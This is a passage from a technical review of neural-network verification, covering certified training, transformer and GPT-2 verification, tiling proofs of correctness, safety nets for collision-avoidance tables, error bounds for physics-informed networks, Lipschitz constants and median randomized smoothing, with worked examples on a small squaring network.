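so we can replace that unit with two unstable ones without changing any output. CROWN could prove f(x) ≤ x for the original network. For the altered one, even the best slopes prove only f(x) ≤ x + 0.125. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter makes older problems harder by turning stable units into unstable ones while leaving the network's function unchanged. SuperSimple solved 52 of its 120 instances, whereas α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them by branching. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in how easily a verifier handles them.

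The type of nonlinearity also affects what can be certified. A verifier can make a ReLU exactly linear with one split, but sines, sigmoids and products stay curved however often it splits, although the curve gets flatter on smaller pieces. Functions that jump are also difficult to verify. One benchmark contains traffic-sign classifiers whose units output only −1 or 1, so a tiny change in a unit's input can flip its output. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the benchmark's 45 properties, and no tool proved any.

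### Training a network so that a verifier can handle it

Since two networks with similar outputs can differ so much in difficulty, engineers can train for the easier one. The usual method runs interval propagation during training. For each example, the program computes limits L and U that contain the output for every input within ε of the example, and it adds the worst error within those limits to the loss. For a regression network with correct value y, a loss of this kind is

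(1 − λ)·(f(x) − y)² + λ·max((U − y)², (L − y)²)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 1 only the worst case counts. The second term favours weights that keep the limits narrow, which usually means smaller weights and fewer unstable units. Kaulen's classifiers were trained with a similar method that combines interval limits with attacks.

Making a network easier to certify reduces its accuracy. The table gives Kaulen's results for the narrower networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks label well over 90 percent of these photographs correctly.

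| Radius on the 0 to 255 pixel scale | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |

Verification had fewer timeouts at the larger radius, even though the regions were four times as wide in every direction. Training for the larger radius simplified the network so much that it became easier to verify, but also reduced its ordinary accuracy by more than a quarter.

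For regression, the loss above has another drawback, because it compares every output in the neighbourhood with the single value y even though the correct output varies. For example, at x = 0.75 with ε = 0.1, the correct value of x² is 0.5625 at the centre and 0.7225 at the upper end, so even a perfect network has a worst-case penalty of 0.16² = 0.0256. Training can reduce this penalty only by flattening the network's output. This is therefore likely to reduce accuracy most where the true function is steep, for instance where a bearing starts to wear quickly. If a reference function is available, an engineer can avoid the problem by comparing each output with the correct value at the same input.

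### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, divide the input into parts, such as words or image patches. A step called attention calculates how strongly each part should influence the others. It multiplies two vectors that both depend on the input, uses a function called softmax to turn the results into positive weights that add up to one, and computes averages with these weights.

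Linear relaxation has difficulty bounding the multiplication tightly. If two numbers lie in intervals of width v and w, even the tightest convex limits on their product can be off by v·w/4. Doubling both widths quadruples this error, whereas the error for a ReLU only doubles when its input interval doubles. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues introduced linear limits for these products with adjustable parameters, much as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes for a ReLU. Their method verified many instances that earlier ones could not, and its advantage grew with the depth of the network.

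The transformers in the competition are still very small. The competition's benchmark for image transformers has two classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads (units that compute attention in parallel). The designers reduced the number of layers and heads and replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with a simpler one. The classifiers label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Each pixel value may change by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. With 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the designers had removed the instances with known counterexamples, so this benchmark is unlikely to expose a wrong proof.

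Verification of language models has so far concentrated on parts of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Researchers who want to interpret a language model often train a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the numbers inside one layer (768 per word or word fragment in GPT-2) from a short list of active features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves upper bounds on the largest error in these real-valued reconstructions over a region that represents replacing words with synonyms.

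The bound was typically below 1 in layer 1 but rose in later layers. The errors that an attack found also rose, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with a loss based on proved limits reduced its bound by about 90 percent. But Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They built a separate region for each layer from the values that disturbed inputs produced there, rather than tracking the disturbance from the text through all earlier layers.

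*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention in GPT-2's first layer, then encloses everything that layer can output and uses the result to certify attention in the second. In these experiments, CROWN did better than interval propagation on small models but worse on GPT-2, so rankings of methods on small networks may not carry over to large ones.

Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard programs for bound propagation must keep all weights and relaxation coefficients on a single graphics card. Relating 100,000 units in one layer to 100,000 in another can take ten billion coefficients, or 40 GB at four bytes each, which is more than the competition's cards can hold. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide the work among several cards with techniques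 that developers already use to train large models. This relieves the memory limit but does not tighten the bounds.

The competition report also lists *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong and colleagues, who develop the verifier NeuralSAT. According to its subtitle, the paper works "towards an abstract domain" for large GPT models, meaning a way to represent sets of values that a verifier can propagate through the network.

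These methods are still far from certifying frontier models. Some openly available language models have around a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 and more than ten million times as many as the competition's image transformers. Language models also generate text one token at a time and feed each token back in as input, so a proof about a long answer would have to keep its bounds tight over thousands of successive runs of the network.

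## Bounding the error against the true function

Unlike a proof of stability, a proof of correctness needs the reference function. The verifier has to bound both that function and the network over the same inputs. How well this works depends on how the engineer knows the reference function.

| What is known about the truth | How to bound the error | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit formula | Bound formula and network on small pieces of the region | The whole region |
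| A finite table | Compare the network with every entry | The entries |
| A simulator that can only be run | Run it at chosen points and add a limit on how fast its output can change | The whole region, if the limit is right |
| A differential equation | Bound how far the network violates the equation, and convert this into an error | The whole region |
| Measurements only | As for the simulator, with a limit that comes from physics | The whole region, if the limit is right |

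The bound in every row is relative to the reference function. If a simulator predicts the wrong stress, a network that provably matches it also predicts the wrong stress.

### The tiling method

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, described a method for proving that a network is correct within a tolerance on every input that can occur. They separate the state of the world, such as the position of a camera, from the network's input, such as the image taken there. The true output depends on the state. The method has five steps:

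1. Divide the possible states into a finite number of cells. The inputs that can arise from cell i form tile i.
2. Compute limits l_i and u_i on the true output in each cell.
3. Find a box of inputs that contains the tile and has a shape the verifier can handle.
4. Use the verifier to compute limits l′_i and u′_i on the network's output over the box.
5. Compute the error bound for the cell, e_i = max(u′_i − l_i, u_i − l′_i).

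The theorem states that the network's error on any possible input is at most the largest e_i, if four conditions hold:

- The tiles together contain every input that can occur.
- For every such input and every true value it could have, some tile contains the input and has limits l_i and u_i that enclose the value.
- Each box contains its tile.
- For every input in box i, the network's output lies between l′_i and u′_i.

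The second condition guarantees that, for any possible input x and any true value y it could have, some tile contains x and has l_i ≤ y ≤ u_i. The last two conditions guarantee that l′_i ≤ f(x) ≤ u′_i. So f(x) exceeds y by at most u′_i − l_i and falls short of it by at most u_i − l′_i.

The bound accounts for every true value an image could have because two camera positions may produce the same image. No network can be right about both positions, and the bound includes this unavoidable error.

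### Ten tiles for the squaring network

For the squaring network, the state and the input are the same number x, and the true function is x². The network's output and x² both increase with x, so the minimum and maximum of each on a tile are its values at the tile's two ends. The table shows five of the ten tiles of width 0.1.

| Tile | Range of x² | Range of f(x) | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
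| 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.81 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.19 |

The largest bound over the ten tiles is 0.21, more than three times the true maximum error of 0.0625. It is too large because the method compares the network's output at 0.8 with the square of 0.7. Even a network that computed x² exactly would get a bound of 0.19, the width of the range of x² on the last tile.

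Finer tiles reduce the excess. With tiles of width w, the bound is at most 0.0625 + 1.5w, which is 0.0775 for a hundred tiles and 0.064 for a thousand. But covering d inputs, each between 0 and 1, takes (1/w)^d tiles. At a width of 0.01, that is 100 tiles for one input, 10,000 for two and ten billion for five.

When the truth has an explicit formula, a verifier can often avoid this cost by bounding the difference f(x) − x² directly. The parabola never lies below its tangents, so on a tile with midpoint m,

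f(x) − x² ≤ f(x) − 2mx + m²

On the tile from 0.7 to 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.5x − 0.5 − 1.5x + 0.5625 = 0.0625 for every x. No other tile gives a larger value. In the other direction, x² lies below the line joining its values at the ends of a tile, which proves that f(x) is never less than x². The same ten tiles therefore certify the exact maximum error. As with linear relaxation, the gain comes from keeping track of how both terms depend on the same x.

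### A camera above a road

Yang and Rinard applied their method to a network that estimates a camera's position from a 32-by-32-pixel image. In their simplified world, a straight road has three painted lines and nothing else on it. The camera's sideways offset varies from −40 to 40 units (a unit is roughly 5 centimetres), and its viewing angle from −60 to 60 degrees. They divided these two ranges into 960,000 cells. For each cell, they used geometry to find the lightest and darkest value each pixel could take, then used a mixed-integer program to find the range of the network's outputs.

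The network's offset error is provably at most 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres. The largest error Yang and Rinard found by sampling was 9.12 units, so most of the bound reflects real error. In 99 percent of the state space by area, the bound is 2.65 units or less. For the angle, the bound is 7.13 degrees and the largest observed error was 4.08 degrees.

The computation took 15 hours on 40 processors. If the camera's height also varied and were divided into 1,000 steps, the same work would take about 20 months. Widening the tiles reduced the total time only up to a width of 0.2. Beyond that, the time rose because more ReLUs had an undecided sign, which made each program harder to solve. Today's verifiers are faster, but they don't change how the number of tiles grows with the number of quantities that vary.

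The proof also requires an exact model of how states produce images, which here is a short calculation that traces a ray from each pixel to the road. No such calculation covers rain, shadows and other cars, so later benchmarks, including the one with the taxiing aircraft, use a generative network instead.

### A simulator that can only be run

Running a simulator at the centre c of a tile gives the true value only at that point. To bound the true value across the whole tile, the engineer needs a number L such that the simulator's output changes by at most L times the change in the input. If no input in the tile is farther than r from c, the true value at every input in the tile is within L·r of the simulator's output at c.

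For x² on [0, 1], L = 2 is enough. With ten runs, one at the centre of each tile, the true function stays within 0.1 of its central value on each tile, and the tiling method certifies an error of 0.24 instead of 0.21. If the engineer can justify only L = 10, the certified error rises to 0.64. More simulator runs can offset a large L, but without a justified L, no number of runs alone can bound the error. If the simulator's source code is available, abstract interpretation can sometimes compute limits on its output over a whole tile directly.

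### Safety nets: comparing a network with a whole table

A table has finitely many entries, so a computer can check them all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two open-source collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The original table holds a score for each possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the highest score. Networks are attractive here because the tables for a real collision-avoidance system need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB.

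Christensen and colleagues train the networks on the complete table and then run them on every entry. Wherever a network's advice differs from the table's, they store the correct advice in a small second table, the safety net. In operation, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. Overfitting is normally a fault, but here it helps because the network only has to memorise a known function.

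| | Turning system | Climbing system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, however inaccurate the networks are. A less accurate network only needs a larger safety net. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation bounds with an error of exactly zero, which is true at the grid points.

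The saving in memory is less convincing. The 4 GiB figure is for a much larger table than the two tested. An ordinary array with one byte of advice per grid point would need about 2 MiB for the turning system and 35 MiB for the climbing system, less than the networks and safety nets together. According to Christensen and colleagues, a more compact format could shrink the larger safety net to roughly a tenth of its size. The method may save memory for larger tables, but these two examples do not show that it does.

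The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs between the grid points. A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds each input to the nearest one. The turning system's grid has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which is one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. The guarantee doesn't establish that the advice for the nearest grid point is right for the actual encounter. Systems using the original tables interpolated between neighbouring scores instead of rounding.

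The guarantee also doesn't cover the real-valued scores. Christensen and colleagues trained the final networks to pick the best advice, which turned a regression problem into classification. The idea carries over to regression if the safety net stores every point where the network and table differ by more than a tolerance. The error bound must then include the effect of rounding inputs to the grid. At the points of a grid with spacing 0.1, the squaring network is wrong by at most 0.06. Between an input and the nearest grid point, x² changes by at most 0.0975, so the total error is at most 0.16.

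An earlier safety net, from 2021, divided the space between grid points into 304,000 boxes. Verifiers checked whether the network's possible advice in each box was consistent with the table, and the safety net stored the boxes where they could not confirm this. This approach applied the tiling method to advice and had the same difficulty with dimensions. The proof covered only three varying inputs, with the aircraft speeds and the time to the closest approach fixed.

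### Networks that solve differential equations

A differential equation specifies how a quantity changes over space or time. Engineers use such equations for heat, stress and flow, but often cannot solve them exactly. A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution. Its training penalises the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation.

The residual contains only the network, its derivatives and known terms, so a verifier can bound it without using the solution. A stability estimate, a theorem about the equation, then converts this bound into a limit on the error. For example, the equation u′ = 2x with u(0) = 0 has the solution x². The squaring network has slope 0.5 up to x = 0.5 and slope 1.5 above it, so its residual f′(x) − 2x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The error starts at zero and changes at the rate given by the residual, so it is at most 0.5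 anywhere on [0, 1].

This proof doesn't use the formula x², but its bound is eight times the true error. The residual changes sign, so the errors it causes partly cancel, but an estimate based only on the residual's largest absolute value can't account for this.

The Poisson equation −u″ = a describes, for example, how a stretched string sags under a load a. If the residual never exceeds ε on an interval of length L, and the network misses the correct values at the ends by at most δ, the error is at most

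ε·L²/8 + δ

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) proves that one network's residual is at most 0.1105 on an interval of length 1. The first term of the bound is then 0.0138, and adding the mismatch at the ends gives a certified error of 0.0162, compared with a true error of 0.0031. The networks use tanh, which is smooth, because a ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks.

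The table compares this result with others. The first row comes from *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows come from Hsiang and colleagues. The row for the Burgers equation gives root-mean-square errors.

| Equation | Certified error | Error found by comparison with a solution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, one space dimension | 0.0035 | 0.0027 | 1.3 |
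| Poisson, one dimension | 0.0162 | 0.0031 | 5 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.372 | 0.0049 | 76 |
| Burgers (viscous flow) | 1.02 | 0.0024 | 430 |
| Helmholtz (vibration) | 18.0 | 0.0007 | 26,000 |

The large certified error in the last row comes from the stability estimate, not the verifier, which found the largest residual, 0.283, to within 0.0006. The Helmholtz equation was close to resonance, where a small disturbance of the right shape produces a huge response. The stability estimate has to allow for that shape, so the certified error is more than 60 times the residual. The network was in fact very accurate, but this method could not have proved it. The problem is worse for chaotic systems, because their worst-case estimates grow exponentially with time.

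Measuring the residual in relative rather than absolute terms sometimes helps. In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, Liu (2026) studies equations from control engineering whose solution V(x) is the total cost a machine accumulates from state x until it settles. If the residual in every state is at most a fraction ε of the cost rate there, the network's error is at most ε·V(x). The theorem requires the machine to stay in the verified region and eventually settle. A small absolute limit on the residual is not enough, because the machine approaches rest over an infinitely long time and tiny errors along the way can add up without limit.

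Liu's example is a pendulum with two state variables. α,β-CROWN proved ε = 0.000033 for a fixed controller and ε = 0.00022 for the equation of the best possible controller, each in about two minutes on one graphics card. In the second case, the controller derived from the network is provably at most 0.044 percent worse than the best possible one. This guarantee is more useful to an engineer than a bound on the network's error because it concerns the machine's behaviour.

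All these bounds are computed after training. In *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) explain that guarantees are rarely possible before training, because for some classes of training problem no algorithm can reliably get close to the optimum. Their method certified networks for the heat and wave equations in up to three space dimensions, with bounds from 0.004 to 0.040 for solutions that start with a peak of 1. These bounds limit the error averaged over space, in some cases including the error in the solution's derivatives, rather than the largest error at any point.

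A mathematical proof needs the same two steps. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, used a network to find an approximate solution to the equations for frictionless flow, one that becomes infinite in finite time. They converted it to splines, which are simpler piecewise formulas, and certified the result. This does not yet prove that such an exact solution exists. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) reduces the missing stability step to a finite list of numerical conditions, which still have to be checked.

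### When there are only measurements

Hsiang and colleagues also tested a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. For one afternoon in July 2023, they proved that its forecast temperature was at most 47.24 °C everywhere in a rectangle around California, including between the points of its grid. The proof does not bound how far the forecast could be from the real temperature, because no known closed-form equation describes everything the model predicts, so there was no residual to bound. Weather data exist only at grid points, so the input between them was also uncertain, and the proof applies to one smooth function fitted to the data.

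For quantities like this, or a helicopter's weight or a bearing's remaining life, the truth is known only where someone has measured it. Suppose there are eleven exact measurements, at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each equals x². Two functions that fit them are

A(x) = x² and B(x) = x² + 1,000·sin²(10πx)

The sine is zero at all eleven points, so A and B produce the same data. At x = 0.05, however, they differ by 1,000, so any network output there is wrong by at least 500 for one of them. A bound on the uniform error that follows from the data alone must hold for both functions, so it cannot be below 500. Replacing 1,000 with a large enough number rules out any other finite bound.

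More data does not help, because for any finite set of points there is a function that is zero at all of them and enormous somewhere in between. Assuming that the true function is smooth does not help either, because B is smooth. Mukherjee and colleagues show that even the mean error can stay large, using functions that are zero at n + 1 evenly spaced points and equal to 1 almost everywhere else. Choosing the points at random can protect against this for the mean error, but not for the uniform error.

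The argument fails once there is a limit on how fast the truth can vary. B has slopes in the tens of thousands. If the true function never changes by more than 2 per unit of x, then every value on [0, 1] lies within 0.1 of a measured one, and two functions that fit the data can differ by at most 0.2. In general, let y_k be the measurement nearest to x, at a distance of at most h, and let L be the largest possible rate of change. Then

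error at x ≤ |f(x) − y_k| + L·h

A verifier can bound the first term around each measurement, and any measurement error has to be added. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a similar theorem for residuals known only at sample points.

The data cannot supply L, because the steepest slope between neighbouring measurements in the example is 1.9 whether the truth is A or B. Sometimes L can be calculated from physics instead. In an elastic beam, stress is proportional to load. For a beam 1 metre long, 5 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres deep, fixed at one end and loaded at the other, the standard formula gives a largest stress of 12 megapascals per kilonewton. If engineers measure the stress at every whole kilonewton, the true value at any load in between is within 6 megapascals of the nearest measurement. This limit holds only as long as the theory does, so it no longer applies if the beam cracks.

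No comparable limit is available for the bearing. Its remaining life falls by one hour with every hour of use, but this law does not determine how remaining life varies with the sensor readings. Two bearings with identical readings may fail hundreds of hours apart because one has a flaw that the sensors do not register. The true life is then not a function of the network's input. If the two lives differ by 300 hours, any network must be wrong by at least 150 hours for one of the bearings.

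## Robustness certificates from Lipschitz constants and random smoothing

Bounding a network's error from measurements requires a limit on how fast the true function can change, which the measurements cannot provide. Anyone with the network's weights can, however, compute a limit on how fast the network's output can change, called a Lipschitz constant. This constant certifies stability without a search over the network. Random smoothing certifies stability without access to the weights by running the network on many noisy copies of an input.

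### Lipschitz constants

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, usually the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). So if the input moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most δ = L·ε. For a regression network, this bound is the same everywhere, so one calculation covers every pair of inputs within ε of each other, including inputs that lie between test points.

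The simplest way to find a valid L is to multiply the constants of the layers (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). The constant of ReLU is 1, and that of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the squaring network, the first layer sends x to both hidden units with weight 1, so its norm is √2 ≈ 1.41. The second layer has weights 0.5 and 1, so its norm is √1.25 ≈ 1.12. The product is about 1.58, slightly above the true constant of 1.5, which is the network's steepest slope. If x moves by 0.1, the output provably moves by at most 0.158.

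L can also replace the verifier in the error bound from measurements. The squaring network's largest error at the eleven measurements of x² used earlier is 0.06, and x² changes by at most 2 per unit on [0, 1]. The network's error on this interval is therefore at most 0.06 + (1.58 + 2)·0.05 ≈ 0.24. This bound is almost four times the true maximum error, but it takes only eleven runs of the network.

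### Why the product becomes loose

The product can be far too high in a deep network. As shown earlier, two ReLUs can reproduce their input exactly:

x = 0.5 + ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)

Each of the two layers in this block has a norm of √2, so the product for the block is 2. Ten such blocks in a row still return x, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 2^10 = 1,024. The product is too large because it includes the case where both ReLUs respond to the same small change, although only one is active at a time. This overestimate doubles with each block.

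Tighter estimates take more computation. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists methods that find the exact constant, such as mixed-integer programming and branch and bound, all of which can take exponential time. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds available in polynomial time but scales badly to deep, wide networks. One can also bound the constant only near one input. The squaring network, for example, has a constant of 0.5 for inputs below 0.5. In a test on a classifier, the local bounds of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) certified disturbances 6.14 times as large, on average, as the product did.

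### Networks built with a fixed constant

Designers can also bound the Lipschitz constant before training. If every layer has a constant of 1, the whole network's constant is at most 1. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, meet this condition and keep the product of the layer constants a fairly tight bound on the network's constant.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained image classifiers of this kind with up to two billion parameters. They left out attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their largest network labelled 57.0 percent of test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 80 percent. Its certified accuracy was 41.2 percent for a Euclidean distance of 36/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A version trained for a distance of 1 reached 41.0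 percent ordinary accuracy and 22.4 percent certified accuracy. The loss of accuracy was smaller on the easier CIFAR-10 photographs, where a network trained with extra synthetic images reached 92.7 percent ordinary accuracy and 81.7 percent certified accuracy at 36/255.

In regression, a fixed Lipschitz constant limits accuracy if the true function is steeper than the constant allows. Between 0.5 and 1, x² rises by 0.75, but a network with a constant of 1 can rise by at most 0.5. Its error must be at least 0.125 at one of the two points, which is twice the squaring network's maximum error. Multiplying the output by 2 removes this limit but also doubles the certified tolerance.

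### Smoothing with a median

The noise in random smoothing is usually Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every input value. For real-valued outputs, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, proposed taking the median of the noisy outputs instead of their mean. Let Q(p, x) be the value that the noisy outputs around x stay below with probability p, so that the smoothed model returns Q(0.5, x). If x′ is within a Euclidean distance ε of x, then

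Q(Φ(−ε/σ), x) ≤ Q(0.5, x′) ≤ Q(Φ(ε/σ), x)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The proof uses the fact that if the centre of Gaussian noise moves by ε, an event that had probability Φ(a) still has probability at least Φ(a − ε/σ). Let t be the upper limit in the formula. With noise around x, the output is at most t with probability Φ(ε/σ). With noise around x′, this probability is at least Φ(0) = 0.5, so the median there is at most t. The lower limit follows in the same way.

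For ε = 0.5σ, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If a bearing's noisy life estimates have a 31st percentile of 480 hours and a 69th percentile of 515 hours, the smoothed estimate stays between those values for every disturbance of up to 0.5σ. For ε = σ, the limits widen to the 16th and 84th percentiles.

The squaring network shows that these limits can be exact. At x = 0.5 with σ = 0.2, the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy input are 0.4 and 0.6. The network's output never falls as x rises, so the matching output percentiles are f(0.4) = 0.2 and f(0.6) = 0.4. These are the network's true minimum and maximum for inputs within 0.1 of 0.5.

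### What the certificate covers

The theorem holds for any network, however large, but it applies to the smoothed model, not the original. At x = 0.25, the spiked squaring network outputs 1.125. With σ = 0.2, only about one noisy input in 5,000 hits the spike, so the smoothed model returns about 0.125. The certificate is valid for the smoothed model, but an engineer who deploys the original network will still get 1.125 at this input.

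The exact percentiles are also unknown, because they would take infinitely many runs. Chiang and colleagues sort the outputs of n runs and choose a position k high enough that the k-th smallest output is probably above the true percentile p. The probability that it is at least as high is

Σ C(n, i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to k − 1

With 99.9 percent confidence, an upper bound on the 69th percentile is roughly the 737th smallest of 1,000 outputs, or the 84th smallest of 100, so fewer runs give wider limits. The confidence applies to each bound separately, so a system that computes a million such bounds could get about a thousand wrong. The median that the system reports is also an estimate from a sample.

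### Why a mean is harder to certify

A few extreme outputs can move a mean a long way but barely affect a median. If the output always lies between l and u and its mean under noise is m, the standard limits on the mean after a disturbance of size ε are

l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) ± ε/σ)

For a life estimate between 0 and 1,000 hours with a mean of 500, ε = 0.5σ gives bounds of 309 and 691 hours, even if nearly all noisy outputs lie between 490 and 510. If the output could reach 10,000 hours, the upper bound would rise to about 1,260. If the output has no maximum, the formula gives no bound, because disturbing the input might make rare, enormous values more frequent.

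Zhang and Frank avoid this problem by using the standard deviation s of the noisy outputs. They prove that the mean moves by at most s·√(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1), which is 0.53s for ε = 0.5σ, and they tighten this bound with the smoothed model's gradient. However, s must be estimated from a sample, which may contain none of the rare extreme values. They acknowledge that their stated confidence is only approximate for a finite sample.

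### Results on regression tasks

Zhang and Frank tested their method on 100 images for each of two tasks. They compared it with α-smoothing, which discards the highest and lowest outputs before averaging. α-smoothing comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, by Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues. The radii below are Euclidean distances with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

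| Task | Tolerance | Mean certified radius | Mean radius, α-smoothing | Images without a certificate, α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a handwritten digit | 10 degrees | 0.210 | 0.120 | 6 |
| Age from a photograph of a face | 6 years | 2.152 | 0.817 | 59 |

If the change is spread evenly over an image, these radii allow each value to change by about 2 levels out of 255 for the digits and 5 for the faces. For the digits, 95 percent of the smoothed model's predictions were both within 10 degrees of the truth and certified at a radius of 0.15. The larger radius for faces is harder to interpret because the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.75, leaves little of a face visible. The smoothed model may therefore be stable partly because it predicts similar ages for different people.

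In a separate test with less noise, an attack exceeded the tolerance for 82 of the digit images, at an average of 3.4 times the certified radius. For two of these images, it did so inside the certified radius, which Zhang and Frank attribute to sampling error.

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues applied α-smoothing to estimates of a camera's position, with tolerances of 1 to 5 metres. Their certificates allow the output to miss the tolerance with a probability of 10 or 20 percent. Newer work on pose (position and orientation) uses reachability analysis, which, like a verifier, encloses all possible outputs. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) models how a camera forms the image of a known object and certifies the error itself, not just stability. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) covers all six dimensions of a pose. None of these papers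 certifies a depth map, which is a network's estimate of the distance to every visible point.

Chiang and colleagues smoothed an object detector, which draws rectangles called bounding boxes around objects. Its average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 48.7 to 32.0 percent. The certified score was only 4.2 percent at a radius of 0.36. An attack lowered the share of objects found by 1.1 percent, so the certificate was probably very loose. *LipSSD* (2026) limits Lipschitz constants inside a detector to make it more robust in tests, but does not certify its boxes.

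Results are better for tasks with fewer inputs. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) used nine observed positions to predict where a pedestrian would be 4.8 seconds later. Smoothing raised one model's average final error only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The certified bound on this error was 2.07 metres for disturbances of up to 0.1 metres in total, or about 3 centimetres per position if spread evenly.

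A single smoothed path can still be misleading when an oncoming driver might either brake or continue. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) therefore proposes keeping separate groups of predictions. In a test on driving-simulator data, the rate of risky decisions was 2.5 percent with this method, 7.5 percent with averaging and 16.5 percent with α-smoothing.

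### Comparison with exhaustive verification

| | Lipschitz bound | Median smoothing | Exhaustive verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model certified | The network itself | The smoothed model | The network itself |
| Scale | Two billion parameters, if built for it | Any network that can run many times per input | Usually far smaller networks or very small regions |
| Tightness | Often very loose, better with a fixed constant | Depends on the spread of noisy outputs | Exact, if the verifier finishes |
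| Certainty | Proof | Chosen confidence for each bound | Proof |

The speed of a smoothed model depends on how many times the network runs for each prediction. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 runs per image, but Bahari and colleagues needed only 100 per path and finished in under 0.1 seconds on one graphics card.

The shape of the input region also matters. If each of d inputs may vary independently by up to ε, the input can move a Euclidean distance of up to ε·√d. For the Airbus stress model, which has 216 inputs, this is 14.7ε, so a Euclidean certificate would have to cover many load combinations that the specification excludes. An exhaustive verifier can use the specified ranges directly, and it settled every test point of that model. Exhaustive verification is therefore the better choice for a network of this size. Lipschitz bounds and random smoothing are mainly useful for networks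 that a verifier cannot handle.

### Are small disturbances the right ones?

Many of these certificates protect against worst-case disturbances, which Brau and colleagues note rarely arise by chance unless they are large. If a network is roughly linear near an input with d values, random noise typically moves the output by only about 1/√d as much as the worst-case disturbance of the same length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that fraction is about 1/388.

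Disturbances that occur in practice, such as glare, dirt on a lens or fog, usually change an image far more than any certified radius allows. The ImageNet radius of 36/255, spread evenly over an image of this size, is less than a tenth of a brightness level per pixel value. Rounding a picture to the usual 256 levels typically changes it by about three times that radius.

One argument for these certificates is that a worst-case bound covers every disturbance within the radius, whether it comes from noise, rounding or an attacker, so nobody has to list the causes. This is a good argument for networks that read a few sensors with known accuracy, such as the helicopter weight estimator, but a much weaker one for cameras. Even against attackers the protection is limited, because the assumed disturbance may not match an attacker's actual strategy, as Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024)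 acknowledge in *RS-Reg*.

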